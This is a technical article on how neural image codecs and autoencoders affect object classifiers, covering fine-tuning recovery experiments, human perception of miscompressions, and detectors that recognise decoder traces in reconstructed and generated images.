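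$$r = \frac{a_2-a_1}{a_0-a_1}.$$

Fine-tuning cannot restore lost details, so an $r$ near 1 means that the copies still contained enough information to identify the class and that the classifier was just unfamiliar with the artefacts. A low $r$ is much weaker evidence that information was lost, because longer training or a different network might have recovered more.

Furutanpey and Bunte (2026), in *On Task Scope and Information Retention in Source Coding*, give an example using CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures with 20 broad classes and 100 narrow ones. They compressed a network's inner features to preserve only its answers about the broad classes. A classifier for the narrow classes, trained on uncompressed features, became more accurate when they refitted it on the decoded features. The compressed files had not changed, so its earlier errors did not prove that the files lacked the information.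 The result also depends on the classifier's input, because one refitted on the reconstructed broad-class scores did worse than the narrow-class classifier had before or after refitting.

A classifier might also improve just because it has trained for longer, so the experiment needs a second classifier that gets the same extra training on the original photographs.

### Hand-designed and learned codecs

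The basic design is several years old. *End-to-end optimized image compression for machines, a study* (2020) compared an off-the-shelf model with one retrained at each quality level. Earlier studies listed in *Distributed Learning and Inference with Compressed Images* (2020) had already found that networks trained on compressed images do better on them. In *Are Visual Recognition Models Robust to Image Compression?* (2023), Janeiro, Frolov and colleagues applied the test to three tasks and four codecs, which are methods of compressing and decompressing images.

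Of the four codecs, BPG and WebP are hand-designed formats, and the M&S and GMM hyperprior codecs are autoencoders. These autoencoders store a small second code describing how likely each value in the main code is, so that likely values take fewer bits. Janeiro and colleagues tested rates from 2 bits per pixel down to 0.1. An uncompressed colour photograph usually takes 24 bits per pixel, and the ImageNet originals, which are already JPEG files, take 5.2.

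The tasks were classification on ImageNet, object detection on COCO and segmentation on ADE20K, a collection of scenes with a class label for every pixel. For each compression level, Janeiro and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for as many steps as the original model had needed to learn the task. They also gave the original models the same extra training on uncompressed images and used whichever version scored higher as the baseline. This extra training improved scores only in detection, so longer training alone cannot explain the recovery in classification and segmentation.

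The segmentation score is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. If $P_c$ is the set of pixels that the network assigns to class $c$ and $G_c$ the set that truly belongs to it, then

$$\mathrm{IoU}_c = \frac{|P_c \cap G_c|}{|P_c \cup G_c|},$$

and mIoU is the average over all classes. If a network marks 100 pixels as cat, the real cat covers 120, and 80 pixels are in both sets, the score for cats is 80/140, or 57%.

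The table shows the results that Janeiro and colleagues state for the strongest compression, 0.1 bits per pixel.

| Task and codec | Originals | Copies | Copies, after fine-tuning | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation (mIoU), GMM hyperprior | 44.5 | 30.5 | 42 | 82% |
| Classification (accuracy, %), BPG | 81 | 59.5 | 73 | 63% |

In detection, the learned codecs lowered scores by 10 points or more at this rate, and fine-tuning reduced the loss to under 5. Janeiro and colleagues conclude that most of the damage comes from unfamiliar artefacts. That conclusion is fair for segmentation but fits the classification results less well, since the fine-tuned network still misclassifies 27% of the copies, compared with 19% of the originals. The 63% figure also comes from BPG, which isn't an autoencoder, so the segmentation result is better evidence about autoencoders.

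After fine-tuning, models lose little performance at lighter compression. With the GMM hyperprior codec, detection scored 42.0 at 0.4 bits per pixel, compared with 42.5 on the originals, and segmentation matched its baseline at 0.6 bits per pixel. Classification needed more bits and was still about two points below its baseline at 1 bit per pixel with every codec.

The best codec depended on the task. BPG did the least harm to classification but the most to segmentation. In detection, a model fine-tuned on BPG copies still scored lower than a model without fine-tuning did on copies from the learned codecs. BPG seems to preserve what identifies the main subject of a picture while damaging what a detector needs to find and outline every object. Any measurement of lost information therefore applies to a particular task.

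### Newer codecs and vision-language models

Codec papers do not always include tests with a retrained classifier. *Variable-Rate Deep Image Compression based on Low-Rank Adaptation by Progressive Learning* (2026), for example, used a pretrained ResNet-18, without retraining it, to classify ten photographs from each ImageNet class and then copies of them from two learned codecs. Such a test cannot separate the effect of lost information from that of unfamiliar artefacts. The same is true of the 4.9-point drop on One-D-Piece copies, since ConvNeXt's weights stayed fixed.

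Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding*, did include retraining, but with vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in words. Let $L(X,\theta)$ be the score of a model with weights $\theta$ on original images $X$, and let $\theta^*$ be the weights that would score highest on the copies $\hat X$. They write the drop as

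$$L(X,\theta)-L(\hat X,\theta) = \underbrace{L(X,\theta)-L(\hat X,\theta^*)}_{\text{information gap}} + \underbrace{L(\hat X,\theta^*)-L(\hat X,\theta)}_{\text{generalisation gap}}.$$

$\theta^*$ cannot be found exactly, so Qwen2.5-VL was fine-tuned instead. The part of the total gap that fine-tuning closed was treated as a lower bound on the generalisation gap, and the rest as an upper bound on the information gap. POPE's questions are about whether a given object is in the picture, while SEEDBench has a wider range of questions, including some about spatial relations. ELIC is a learned codec trained for pixel accuracy. ILLM uses adversarial training, so its decoder tends to add plausible detail that was not in the original image.

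| Test and codec | Originals | Copies | Copies, after fine-tuning | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, JPEG | 86.2 | 49.9 | 79.4 | 81% |
| POPE, ELIC | 86.2 | 76.4 | 82.3 | 60% |
| POPE, ILLM | 86.2 | 61.4 | 74.0 | 51% |
| SEEDBench, JPEG | 73.8 | 60.6 | 64.3 | 28% |
| SEEDBench, ELIC | 73.8 | 65.3 | 69.5 | 49% |
| SEEDBench, ILLM | 73.8 | 56.1 | 58.6 | 14% |

With JPEG, fine-tuning recovered most of the loss on one test and about a quarter on the other, so the 82% from Janeiro and colleagues does not hold generally. One possible reason for the difference is that a model can fail a yes-or-no test by favouring one answer, which a little training corrects, whereas it can't answer questions about details that the image no longer contains.

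The share was lower for ILLM than for ELIC on both tests. This would fit the idea that a network can learn to discount blur but cannot tell real fur from invented fur. But the ILLM copies started with much lower scores, and heavier compression could also explain the difference.

The formula compares the fine-tuned model with the original one, $L(X,\theta)$, rather than with a model that had the same extra training on uncompressed images. If that training would have raised scores on the originals as well, the formula counts the improvement as generalisation and makes the information gap look too small. The design of Janeiro and colleagues avoids this problem.

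### Training on an autoencoder's images and testing on photographs

The experiment can also be reversed, by training a classifier on an autoencoder's images and testing it on photographs. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, used this method to judge image generators. They replaced every photograph in the ImageNet training set with a generated image of the same class, trained a new ResNet-50 on these images and tested it on the real validation photographs. Its accuracy is the Classification Accuracy Score. A generator needs recognisable and varied images to score well, because a classifier that has seen only one kind of balloon will miss the others.

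A high score does not prove that the generator is good. A generator that had memorised the training photographs would score as well as the photographs themselves, and one that mixed real photographs with noise unlike any photograph could too.

A classifier trained on images generated by VQ-VAE-2 scored 54.83% on real test photographs, while one trained on real photographs reached 73.09%. When Razavi and colleagues passed the test photographs through VQ-VAE-2 before classifying them, the classifier trained on generated images improved to 58.74% without retraining. Like that classifier's training images, the test images now lacked fine detail and noise. Ravuri and Vinyals also trained a classifier on VQ-VAE-2 reconstructions of the real training photographs.

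| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Photographs | 73.09% |
| Reconstructions of photographs | Photographs | 69.90% |
| Generated images | Reconstructions of photographs | 58.74% |
| Generated images | Photographs | 54.83% |

Matching the artefacts thus closed 3.91 points, or about a fifth, of the 18.26-point gap between generated and real training images. The remaining 14.35 points have several causes. Generated images may show too few variants of a class or get its content wrong, and both kinds of image lack details that the code could not hold. The benefit from matching alone was probably larger than 3.91 points, because reconstructing the test photographs removes information as well as the mismatch.

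The classifier trained on reconstructions lost only 3.19 points, so about 15 of the 18 points of loss arose when generated images replaced reconstructions. The main problem was in the generated codes, not the decoder. Differences of 3 or 4 points are unlikely to be accidents of training, since two training set-ups that Ravuri and Vinyals compared gave accuracies within 0.4 points of each other.

The table omits two combinations. Testing a classifier trained on photographs on reconstructions would show the usual drop in performance. Training and testing one on reconstructions would show how much of that drop disappears when the training and test images have the same artefacts. Adding both results would have completed this version of the retraining experiment.

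The reconstructions scored much worse on the Fréchet Inception distance, or FID, which uses the same formula as rFID to compare any two collections of images. Razavi and colleagues report that just compressing the original photographs raised FID from about 2 to about 10, which they attribute to the Inception network's sensitivity to slight blur. Ravuri and Vinyals measured an FID of 8.69 for the reconstructions of the training set. BigGAN-deep, a generator that makes images without an autoencoder, had a better FID of 7.42 at one setting, but a classifier trained on its images reached only 39.07% accuracy on photographs, compared with 69.90% for one trained on the reconstructions. Inception, like any classifier with fixed weights, reacts to artefacts that only slightly reduce the accuracy of a classifier trained on them.

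Razavi and colleagues therefore also compared generated images with reconstructions instead of photographs, and called the result FID*. Both sets of images have passed through the same decoder, so FID* is a reasonable way to judge the generated codes, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how the decoder's artefacts affect a classifier.

### Classifying from the code

If a classifier still does worse after retraining, the loss could have occurred in the encoder or the decoder. Write $Y$ for the class, $X$ for the photograph, $Z$ for its code and $\hat X$ for the decoded image. Mutual information $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and no processing step can increase it, so

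$$I(Y;\hat X) \le I(Y;Z) \le I(Y;X).$$

A decoder can therefore lose information about the class but cannot add any. In *Towards Image Understanding from Deep Compression without Decoding*, Torfason, Mentzer and colleagues (2018) in effect tested how much it loses. They trained one network on decoded images and another directly on the codes. For the second, they removed the first layers of a ResNet-50 and added later ones, which kept the amount of computation almost the same. They also trained segmentation versions of both on PASCAL VOC. On the original photographs, accuracy was 71.06% and mIoU was 65.75.

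| Bits per pixel | Accuracy from image | Accuracy from code | mIoU from image | mIoU from code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.635 | 68.26% | 67.68% | 62.97 | 62.86 |
| 0.330 | 65.18% | 64.78% | 60.75 | 61.12 |
| 0.0983 | 55.30% | 55.18% | 52.97 | 54.62 |

For classification, results from the two inputs never differ by more than 0.6 points. At the lowest rate, both networks are nearly 16 points below the baseline. Unfamiliar artefacts cannot explain this loss, because both networks learned from compressed inputs. Most of it probably occurs before decoding. The total loss is about twice the 8-point loss that remained with BPG in the work of Janeiro and colleagues, but they used a different codec and classifier.

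Part of the loss arose because Torfason and colleagues had trained the encoder to minimise squared error, which, as the striped patch showed, is a poor guide to what matters in an image. When they trained the encoder, decoder and classifier together, accuracy at the lowest rate was 2 points higher than when they gave only the autoencoder more training. The code could therefore hold more class information than it did after training on squared error alone.

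In segmentation at the lowest rate, the network did 1.65 points better from the code than from the decoded picture, possibly because the decoder blurred the boundaries between objects. Furutanpey and Bunte found the opposite with compressed indoor photographs. Networks they trained to read depth and object classes straight from the code did worse than frozen networks, trained earlier on ordinary photographs, that were given the decoded pictures. The decoder had added no information, but it had put what was in the code into a form that an existing network could use. A poor result from a code is therefore weak evidence that the code is missing information.

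### Shortcuts and classes that do not recover

Even if fine-tuning fully restores accuracy, the classifier may be using different evidence. In the butterfly example, the code might have lost the wing pattern that separates the two species. If photographers usually found one species on thistles and the other on clover, fine-tuning could teach the classifier to tell them apart by the flower. Accuracy on test photographs from the same collection would recover completely, correctly showing that the copies contained information about the class. But the wing pattern would still be missing, and the classifier would misidentify a butterfly that had landed on the other species' usual plant.

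A decoder could also create a shortcut by giving one animal's fur a characteristic false texture. A fine-tuned classifier could learn to recognise the animal by that texture, which would work until someone changed the codec. Testing the classifier on original photographs, copies from other codecs and photographs from another source would expose these shortcuts. Janeiro and colleagues ran none of these tests on their fine-tuned models.

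Zhang and colleagues did test other codecs. They retrained only the part of the model that processes images, so that its features for a copy, $f'(\hat x)$, would match the original network's features for the uncompressed picture, $f(x)$, by minimising

$$\|f'(\hat x)-f(x)\|_2^2 .$$

This loss uses no class labels, which makes shortcuts like the thistle one less likely. The training images were copies of more than 110,000 COCO pictures, compressed with JPEG, ELIC or ILLM. The network also received the codec and compression level as input. For a codec it had not been trained on, Zhang and colleagues entered the most similar one from training.

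Averaged over bitrates, POPE scores rose by 3.0 points for the hand-designed codec HM, 3.3 for the learned codec MLICpp and 2.2 for DiffEIC, whose decoder is a diffusion model. SEEDBench scores rose by 3.1 points for HM and 1.2 for MLICpp, but fell by 0.2 for DiffEIC. So the network had learned something more general than the artefacts of three codecs, though it helped less reliably with a new type of decoder. Gains were also small for StableCodec, a diffusion codec from 2025, at 2.9 points on POPE and 0.6 on SEEDBench.

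Without information about the codec and compression level, the network retrained to handle artefacts sometimes did worse as image quality improved. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it had learned corrections for badly damaged images and then applied them to images that needed little correction.

Retraining did little to help the network read text in compressed images. On OCRBench, a test of reading text in 1,000 images, the retrained network gained 14 points on ILLM copies and 1.3 on StableCodec copies. A larger version of the same model, without retraining, had lost 317 points on ILLM copies and 662 on StableCodec copies. The two versions are not strictly comparable, but the gains are so much smaller than the losses that most of the letters were probably unrecoverable, which agrees with the VQGAN experiments on text.

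An average recovery can also hide classes that never recover. Janeiro and colleagues still had a loss of 2.5 mIoU points on ADE20K, whose standard benchmark has 150 classes. Eight classes with average scores could have fallen to zero while the other 142 recovered completely, and the overall loss would have been no more than 2.5 points. Janeiro and colleagues report only averages, so their results cannot rule this out.

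Ravuri and Vinyals found that a classifier trained on generated images can fail completely on particular classes. A classifier trained on images from BigGAN-deep, at the generator's best setting, was 42.65% accurate overall but misclassified every photograph in four classes, including balloons and spatulas. A classifier trained on VQ-VAE-2 images got at least some photographs right in every class. Compared with training on real photographs, its accuracy fell most for guillotines and fur coats and rose for 31 classes. Each class had only 50 test photographs, so some of those 31 improvements may be due to chance.

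A classifier's decisions can stay the same even when an image loses information. Furutanpey and Bunte rebuilt pictures of indigo buntings and blue grosbeaks from the inner features of an ImageNet classifier. The chestnut wing patch that helps to tell the birds apart faded in pictures rebuilt from later layers, but the ImageNet decisions did not change. New classifiers trained to recognise bird species told the two apart 93.3% of the time from the late features and 82.5% of the time from the pictures rebuilt from those features. The test had only 60 photographs, so the gap amounts to six or seven photographs. Even so, the result suggests that a flip rate of zero does not prove that a copy is complete, since a classifier responds to lost details only if its own classes depend on them.

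## Whether people and trained detectors can tell reconstructions from real images

People and object classifiers are sensitive to different changes in a reconstructed image. When the bunting's wing patch faded, the ImageNet classifier's predictions stayed the same, but a birdwatcher comparing the two pictures would probably have seen the change. A network trained only to separate real images from artificial ones can detect traces that people don't see and that may not affect an object classifier.

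### What people notice

In their 2024 taxonomy, Hofer and Böhme call a changed detail a miscompression if a person would describe that part of the picture differently in the copy than in the original. They inspected reconstructions of 552 images by eye and found miscompressions from all five neural codecs they tried.

They sort the errors by how the picture changes. In an amplitude error, brightness, colour or fine detail becomes weaker or stronger, so a car's brake lights go out or the cross disappears from a church tower. In a geometry error, parts of the picture shift, turn or dissolve, as when a leaf came out looking like a crack in the floor. A shape error changes an outline, as when the 8 on a camera lens became a 6, or an arrow-shaped traffic light became a round one.

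In another example, the digits 2264-7668 in a photograph became 2254-7664 in a copy from HiFiC, a codec with an adversarially trained decoder. Google's text recognition software also read the altered digits. In a JPEG file of the same size, the digits were hard to read, so a viewer could tell not to trust them.

Miscompressions mostly affected small details and were less likely in pictures of one large object against a flat background. They are therefore more likely to explain lost words and faces than the drop in ImageNet accuracy. Hofer and Böhme did not measure how common miscompressions are. They also saw altered textures, which a classifier could still react to, but left them out of the taxonomy because the meaning had not changed.

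In *When the Codec Hallucinates*, Hofer and Böhme (2026) tested whether other people see these errors in the same way by showing 115 computer science students pairs of pictures in a laboratory, with the original always on the left. Across twelve scenes, each student saw six miscompressed copies, three JPEG copies, two neurally compressed copies without a miscompression, and one copy identical to the original. Students who saw a difference rated, on a six-point scale, whether it could cause a misunderstanding, whether it came from intentional editing, and whether it came from uncontrolled distortion such as compression.

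The table gives the effect of a miscompression on the ratings, in steps on that scale, compared with the other copies and adjusted for differences between students and between scenes. Cohen's $d$ is the size of that effect divided by the statistical model's residual standard deviation. The last column gives the corresponding effect of JPEG compression.

| Rating | Effect of miscompression | Cohen's $d$ | Effect of JPEG |
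|---|---|---|---|
| Could cause a misunderstanding | +0.98 | 0.86 | −1.03 |
| Intentional editing | +0.99 | 0.78 | −1.11 |
| Uncontrolled distortion | −0.71 | 0.64 | +0.79 |

The students recognised JPEG damage as damage, but they tended to think someone had edited the miscompressed pictures. This is understandable, since until recently a clean-looking change to one object nearly always meant that someone had edited the picture.

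Students reported a difference in about 89% of the pairs that differed. Only six of the 115 reported one in the identical pair, even though the instructions said that the pictures were not identical, so they were not answering yes by default. But the study did not record which difference they saw. In one scene, a wind sock lost its red colour, yet students thought this copy no more likely to mislead than the control copy. Hofer and Böhme suggest that the students had noticed the general blur instead. In another scene, 94% of students noticed a difference in the miscompressed copy, but all of them noticed one in the neural copy that had no miscompression, probably because it smoothed the skin of a hand.

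The 89% also depends on seeing the original next to the copy, and the recipient of a compressed picture normally has only the copy. Hofer and Böhme chose the scenes by hand to show a range of errors, so a different selection would change the averages. Only 64% of students noticed any difference in a copy where open window shades appeared closed.

### Classifiers trained to spot generated images

In *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (2024), You, Zhang and colleagues trained networks to distinguish photographs from the output of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. For the ImageNet tests, they used 100,000 training images and 50,000 test images from each source. They also trained networks to tell one generator from another, and checked that the networks failed when both sets of images came from the same generator.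 Guessing would achieve 50% accuracy.

| Sets to be separated | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sets from the same U-ViT model | 50.8% | 50.2% | 50.6% |
| Photographs and U-ViT-H/2 | 99.95% | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| Photographs and EDM2-XXL | 99.7% | 86.4% | 95.2% |
| U-ViT-H/2 and DiT-XL/2 | 99.7% | 97.6% | 86.1% |
| EDM2-XS and EDM2-XXL | 74.9% | 57.4% | 59.6% |

U-ViT-H/2 and DiT-XL/2 have almost the same FID (2.29 and 2.27), yet the networks separated their images easily. EDM2-XS and EDM2-XXL, the smallest and largest models of one family, have FIDs that differ much more (2.91 and 1.81), but two of the three networks did little better than guessing when telling them apart. You et al. attribute this to the design and training that the two EDM2 models share. If so, the networks respond more to how an image was made than to how good it looks.

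Nineteen graduate students could not tell U-ViT images from DiT images, even with examples to refer to. But when asked which EDM2 picture was better, they separated the two EDM2 models about as well as the networks did. The networks did much better than the students on photographs and U-ViT images.

Even when trained on only the central 16 × 16 pixels of each image, a ResNet-50 separated photographs from U-ViT images with 99.8% accuracy. A patch that small rarely shows a recognisable object, so the difference must be present in small areas of texture. Filtering the images reduced accuracy substantially only when it left only the lowest frequencies, which carry the coarse layout.

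A detector's failure to tell generated images from real ones is harder to interpret than its success, because the detector may have missed a difference that exists. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pictures, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch separated photographs from images made by the generator EDM only 56% of the time. The same architecture reached 96% when training started from ImageNet weights.

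None of this evidence isolates the effect of the autoencoder. A generated image can differ from photographs because of the decoder or because the generator produced an unusual code. Testing reconstructions of photographs would have separated these two causes, but You and colleagues did not do so.

### Encoding an image a second time

One way to look for the decoder's contribution is to pass an image through the autoencoder and measure how much it changes. Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024), in *AEROBLADE*, made this into a detector that needs no training. For an image $x$ and an autoencoder with encoder $E_i$ and decoder $D_i$, the reconstruction error is

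$$\Delta_i(x) = d\big(x, D_i(E_i(x))\big),$$

where $d$ is a distance between images. The detector calculates this error for several known autoencoders and keeps the smallest one, $\min_i \Delta_i(x)$. If it is below a chosen threshold, the detector classifies the image as generated.

This works because a decoder can output only certain images. A photograph usually contains details that the code cannot hold, so it changes when the autoencoder rebuilds it. An image from the decoder has already lost those details. In the striped patch from earlier, a photograph may come back with its black and white stripes swapped, but a patch from the decoder already has its stripes in the order the decoder tends to produce. With a VQ-VAE, if the encoder picks the same codebook entries the second time, the second copy is identical to the first.

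Ricker and colleagues tested a detector on 1,000 photographs and 1,000 images from each of seven generators. The detector used two VAEs from Stable Diffusion and a VQ-VAE from the generator Kandinsky 2.1. They scored it by average precision, which is 1 when every generated image ranks ahead of every photograph and about 0.5 for random ranking. Scores ranged from 0.978 to 0.999. With a threshold that misclassified 5% of photographs, the detector identified 96.3% to 99.9% of the generated images.

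AEROBLADE's performance depends heavily on which autoencoder it uses. On Stable Diffusion 1.1 images, it scored 0.992 with the matching autoencoder and 0.543 with Kandinsky's. The matching autoencoder also gave the smallest reconstruction error for essentially every image from the open generators, so AEROBLADE can often identify which autoencoder made a picture. Midjourney's autoencoder is not public, but Stable Diffusion 2's rebuilt Midjourney images so closely that detection was nearly perfect.

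AEROBLADE's performance also depends on how it measures the distance between an image and its reconstruction. With squared error, average precision on Stable Diffusion 1.1 images fell to 0.534. Comparing activations in the second of VGG16's five layers worked best, which suggests that most of the evidence is in fine detail. The reconstruction error increased with a patch's complexity in photographs, but much less so in generated images. Pictures with little detail, such as logos, are therefore harder for AEROBLADE to classify.

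An image that has already been through an autoencoder will probably change less on a second pass than a fresh photograph. Paired tests of object classifiers may therefore underestimate the flip rate on original photographs if they use generated images or photographs already compressed with the same codec.

### Training on photographs and their copies

A trained detector can learn to rely on a difference that comes from how its training images were prepared. Corvi and colleagues trained an earlier detector on generated images that were all 256 × 256 pixels and photographs that were often larger. Cropping and resizing during training therefore shrank many photographs but only ever enlarged generated images. Sundara Rajan, Ojha and colleagues showed that this detector had learned to treat shrinking as a sign of a real image (*Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*,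 2024). When they shrank generated images, the detector rated them much less likely to be fake.

To solve this, they used reconstructions as the artificial images. They passed 179,257 photographs through the autoencoder of an early latent diffusion model, without running the diffusion model itself, and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to separate the photographs from their copies. Each copy had the same content and size as its photograph. In the better-performing version, each photograph was in the same training batch as its copy, and both were cropped identically.

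They then tested both the detector and AEROBLADE on fully generated images, a kind the detector had never seen in training. The table shows the percentage of images each classified correctly, before and after random compression, resizing, blurring and colour changes.

| Image source | AEROBLADE | AEROBLADE, processed images | Paired training | Paired training, processed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
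| Photographs and artworks | 96.6 | 96.9 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| Stable Diffusion | 74.5 | 28.1 | 99.6 | 88.1 |
| Midjourney | 99.5 | 61.8 | 99.4 | 72.4 |
| Kandinsky | 99.3 | 27.6 | 99.6 | 68.6 |
| Playground | 14.9 | 3.2 | 99.5 | 76.4 |
| PixArt-α | 75.9 | 10.2 | 100 | 86.1 |
| Latent consistency model | 100.0 | 4.6 | 100 | 91.1 |

This comparison is much better evidence about autoencoders than the diffusion experiments are, because the photographs and their reconstructions showed the same scenes. The decoder alone leaves a trace that a network can learn to detect, and the same trace appears in images decoded from generated codes.

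The trace also depends little on the objects in the picture. Sundara Rajan and colleagues trained another detector on 100,000 abstract patterns drawn by short graphics programs, paired with their copies. Although its training data contained no photographs, it detected at least 98% of unprocessed images from every generator in the table. It was less accurate on real pictures, classifying 85% of them correctly.

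Even paired images can differ in unintended ways. Some of the training photographs contained traces of WebP compression that their copies lacked, so the detector learned to associate WebP with real images. Stronger WebP compression made it more likely to classify generated images as real. The detector also identified only 25.9% of 1,950 images from FLUX.1-dev, which uses a very different autoencoder. Its code has 16 channels, compared with four in most Stable Diffusion models. FLUX.1-dev images may still contain traces that the detector had not learned to recognise.

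AEROBLADE performs poorly on images that have undergone ordinary processing that a website might apply. Researchers reported in August 2026 that reconstruction-based detectors are also vulnerable to deliberate attack.

### Traces of upsampling

Part of a decoder's trace may come from the way it enlarges its code. To turn a 32 × 32 grid into a 256 × 256 image, a decoder typically doubles the width and height three times. One method is to put a zero after each value and then apply a learned filter. If $u$ is a row of $N$ values with discrete Fourier transform $U$, the row with zeros added has the transform

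$$V[k] = U[k \bmod N], \qquad k = 0,\dots,2N-1.$$

The original frequencies therefore appear both where they belong and as a high-frequency copy. The filter should remove the copy, but training does not force it to do so completely. Suppose the row contained only ones before the zeros were added, and the filter adds each value to its own position and both neighbouring positions. The output alternates between 1 and 2, which becomes a fine grid in two dimensions. The grid is avoidable, since a filter with weights 0.5, 1 and 0.5 would give 1 everywhere. Repeating each value instead of adding zeros weakens the high-frequency copy but does not generally eliminate it.

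Rafi, Rosa and colleagues (2026) report in *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images* that earlier forensic work often found high-frequency traces in artificial images, some of them visible to the naked eye. To find out whether artificial images would pass as real without these traces, they blurred, shrank, cropped or simplified both real and artificial images and trained detectors from scratch each time.

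The generators tested included VD VAE, a deep variational autoencoder that produces faces from sampled codes. The best detector distinguished its faces from photographs with 95.8% accuracy after a blur with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, and 91.9% after shrinking to 16 × 16 pixels. Accuracy was still 70.3% when a segmentation network had reduced every face to a label map. The fine grid left by upsampling could not survive that reduction, so the generated faces also differ from photographs in other ways.

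But these faces were sampled from a generator, which also determined their poses and proportions. A reconstruction takes its layout from a photograph, so its label map should usually be much closer to the original's. Some of the differences that Rafi and colleagues found have even less to do with decoding. When they shrank ImageNet photographs and Stable Diffusion 1.4 images to a single pixel, a detector was still right 68.6% of the time. A single pixel shows little more than the average colour, so the two collections must have differed in overall colour or brightness.

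### From a detector to an object classifier

These experiments show that copies and generated images carry a signal that a network can find, but not that an object classifier uses it. In an extreme example, Rafi and colleagues blurred handwritten digits very slightly, or reduced their 256 grey levels to 64, and a ResNet trained for the purpose recognised the altered images more than 90% of the time. They did not run a digit classifier on the altered images, but one would almost certainly still classify nearly every digit correctly.

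The reverse inference is stronger. Let $A$ be the best accuracy that any detector could achieve on equal numbers of originals $x$ and copies $\hat x$. For any class $k$,

$$\big|P(\hat y(x)=k)-P(\hat y(\hat x)=k)\big| \le 2A-1.$$

If an object classifier answers "dog" more often on copies than on originals, we could use it as a detector by guessing "copy" whenever it answers "dog". Its accuracy would be one half plus half the difference in frequency. If no detector can beat 50%, the classifier must therefore answer "dog" equally often on both sets, though its answers on individual images could still change as long as the changes balanced out. At a detector accuracy of 99.95%, the difference in frequency could be anywhere from 0 to 99.9 percentage points.

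The signal seems to weaken, but not disappear, as it passes through VGG16, an ImageNet classifier. In AEROBLADE, the deepest of the five VGG16 layers separated Stable Diffusion 1.1 images from photographs with an average precision of 0.867, compared with 0.979 for the second layer. You et al. trained linear detectors on the features of two frozen networks that had learned from ImageNet without labels. The detector using MAE's features identified U-ViT images with 91.7% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for the one using MoCo v3's, although MoCo v3's features are normally better for recognising objects. Features that are good for recognising objects may therefore carry less of the signal, but two networks are too few to establish a rule.

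Object classifiers seem to react to some artefacts, since their ImageNet accuracy falls on copies and partly recovers after fine-tuning. Researchers could test whether detectors use the same artefacts by running a detector and an object classifier on the same copies, then checking whether the classifier changes its prediction more often on copies with stronger traces than on equally detailed copies with weaker ones. A more direct test would be to remove the traces until a newly trained detector fails, then see whether the classifier's accuracy recovers. None of these detector studies ran either test.

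## Tests on images that have no real original

A detector trained only on photographs and their reconstructions can also recognise images from Stable Diffusion, because a VAE decoder produces both the reconstructions and the generated images. Stable Diffusion removes noise from a random code, guided by a text prompt, and the decoder then turns the code into pixels. If the decoder's blur and false texture mislead classifiers, they should do so on generated images too.

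However, there is no photograph to compare such an image with, so any drop in accuracy is harder to explain. The generator chooses its own poses, backgrounds and styles, so the content changes along with the artefacts. The label may also be wrong. If the prompt asks for a goldfinch and the generator draws a canary, the test counts "canary" as an error. Let $v$ be the share of images that really show the intended class, $a$ the classifier's accuracy on those images, and $b$ how often it gives the intended label to the others. The measured accuracy is then

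$$A = v\,a + (1-v)\,b.$$

Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on both photographs and valid generated images. If only 80% of the generated images are valid and $b$ is zero, its measured accuracy on the generated images is 72%, and the 18-point drop comes entirely from the generator.

### Images made from class names

Bansal and Grover (2023), in *Leaving Reality to Imagination*, generated 50,000 test images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the same number as in ImageNet's validation set. They put the 1,000 class names into 80 templates to make prompts such as "a photo of a dog". They then tested several classifiers on both sets.

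One of these was CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions from the web. It can classify a picture without ImageNet training by choosing the class name that best matches it, which is known as zero-shot classification. Bansal and Grover also used CLIP to remove doubtful images from both sets, namely those that scored below 0.3 when compared with the caption "a photo of a [class]".

| Classifier | Photographs | Generated | Photographs, filtered | Generated, filtered |
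|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3% | 55.9% | 90.8% | 73.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | 88.5% | 66.2% | 94.4% | 82.3% |
| MaxViT-XL | 88.3% | 68.6% | 94.5% | 79.9% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 81.3% | 64.1% | 90.7% | 78.4% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 68.3% | 71.9% | 83.1% | 85.6% |
| ResNeXt-101, also trained on generated images | 80.4% | 89.0% | 91.0% | 97.0% |

The first four classifiers lost 17 to 23 points on the generated images, and 12 to 18 points after filtering. These drops are much larger than the 4.9 points that ConvNeXt lost on the best One-D-Piece copies, but wrong labels could explain part of them. Twenty computer science students judged whether pictures contained their intended class, and said yes for 96% of the real images and 86% of the generated ones. If we use these figures for $v$ and set $b$ to zero, ResNeXt-101's accuracy on valid images would be 82.6% for photographs and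 65.0% for generated images, still a gap of 17.6 points. This correction is very rough because the students saw only ten pictures of each kind, and the difference between 96% and 86% amounts to one picture.

The CLIP filter happens to leave the same gap of 17.6 points, but it must have removed many correctly labelled photographs that were hard to recognise, as well as wrongly labelled ones. Removing the 4% of photographs that the students doubted could raise ResNeXt-101's accuracy on photographs to at most 82.6%, whereas the filter raised it to 90.8%. If the filter also removed generated images that were hard to recognise, the filtered comparison covers only the easier part of each set.

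Zero-shot CLIP was slightly more accurate on generated images than on photographs. Bansal and Grover point out that Stable Diffusion uses CLIP to interpret its prompts, so the generator and the classifier interpret class names in partly the same way. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet photographs raised its accuracy on photographs by 13.0 points but lowered it on generated images by 7.8. The decoder's artefacts were the same before and after fine-tuning, so the artefacts alone do not lower every classifier's accuracy by 20 points. Fine-tuning may have made CLIP more sensitive to them, or it may have fitted CLIP more closely to the content and style of ImageNet photographs.

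Style probably explains much of the drop. The templates include requests for tattoos, graffiti, sculptures, and embroidered or plastic versions of an object. Unusual styles can cause a large drop even without an autoencoder. A ResNeXt-50 trained on photographs scored 78.4% on ImageNet but only 42.2% on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.

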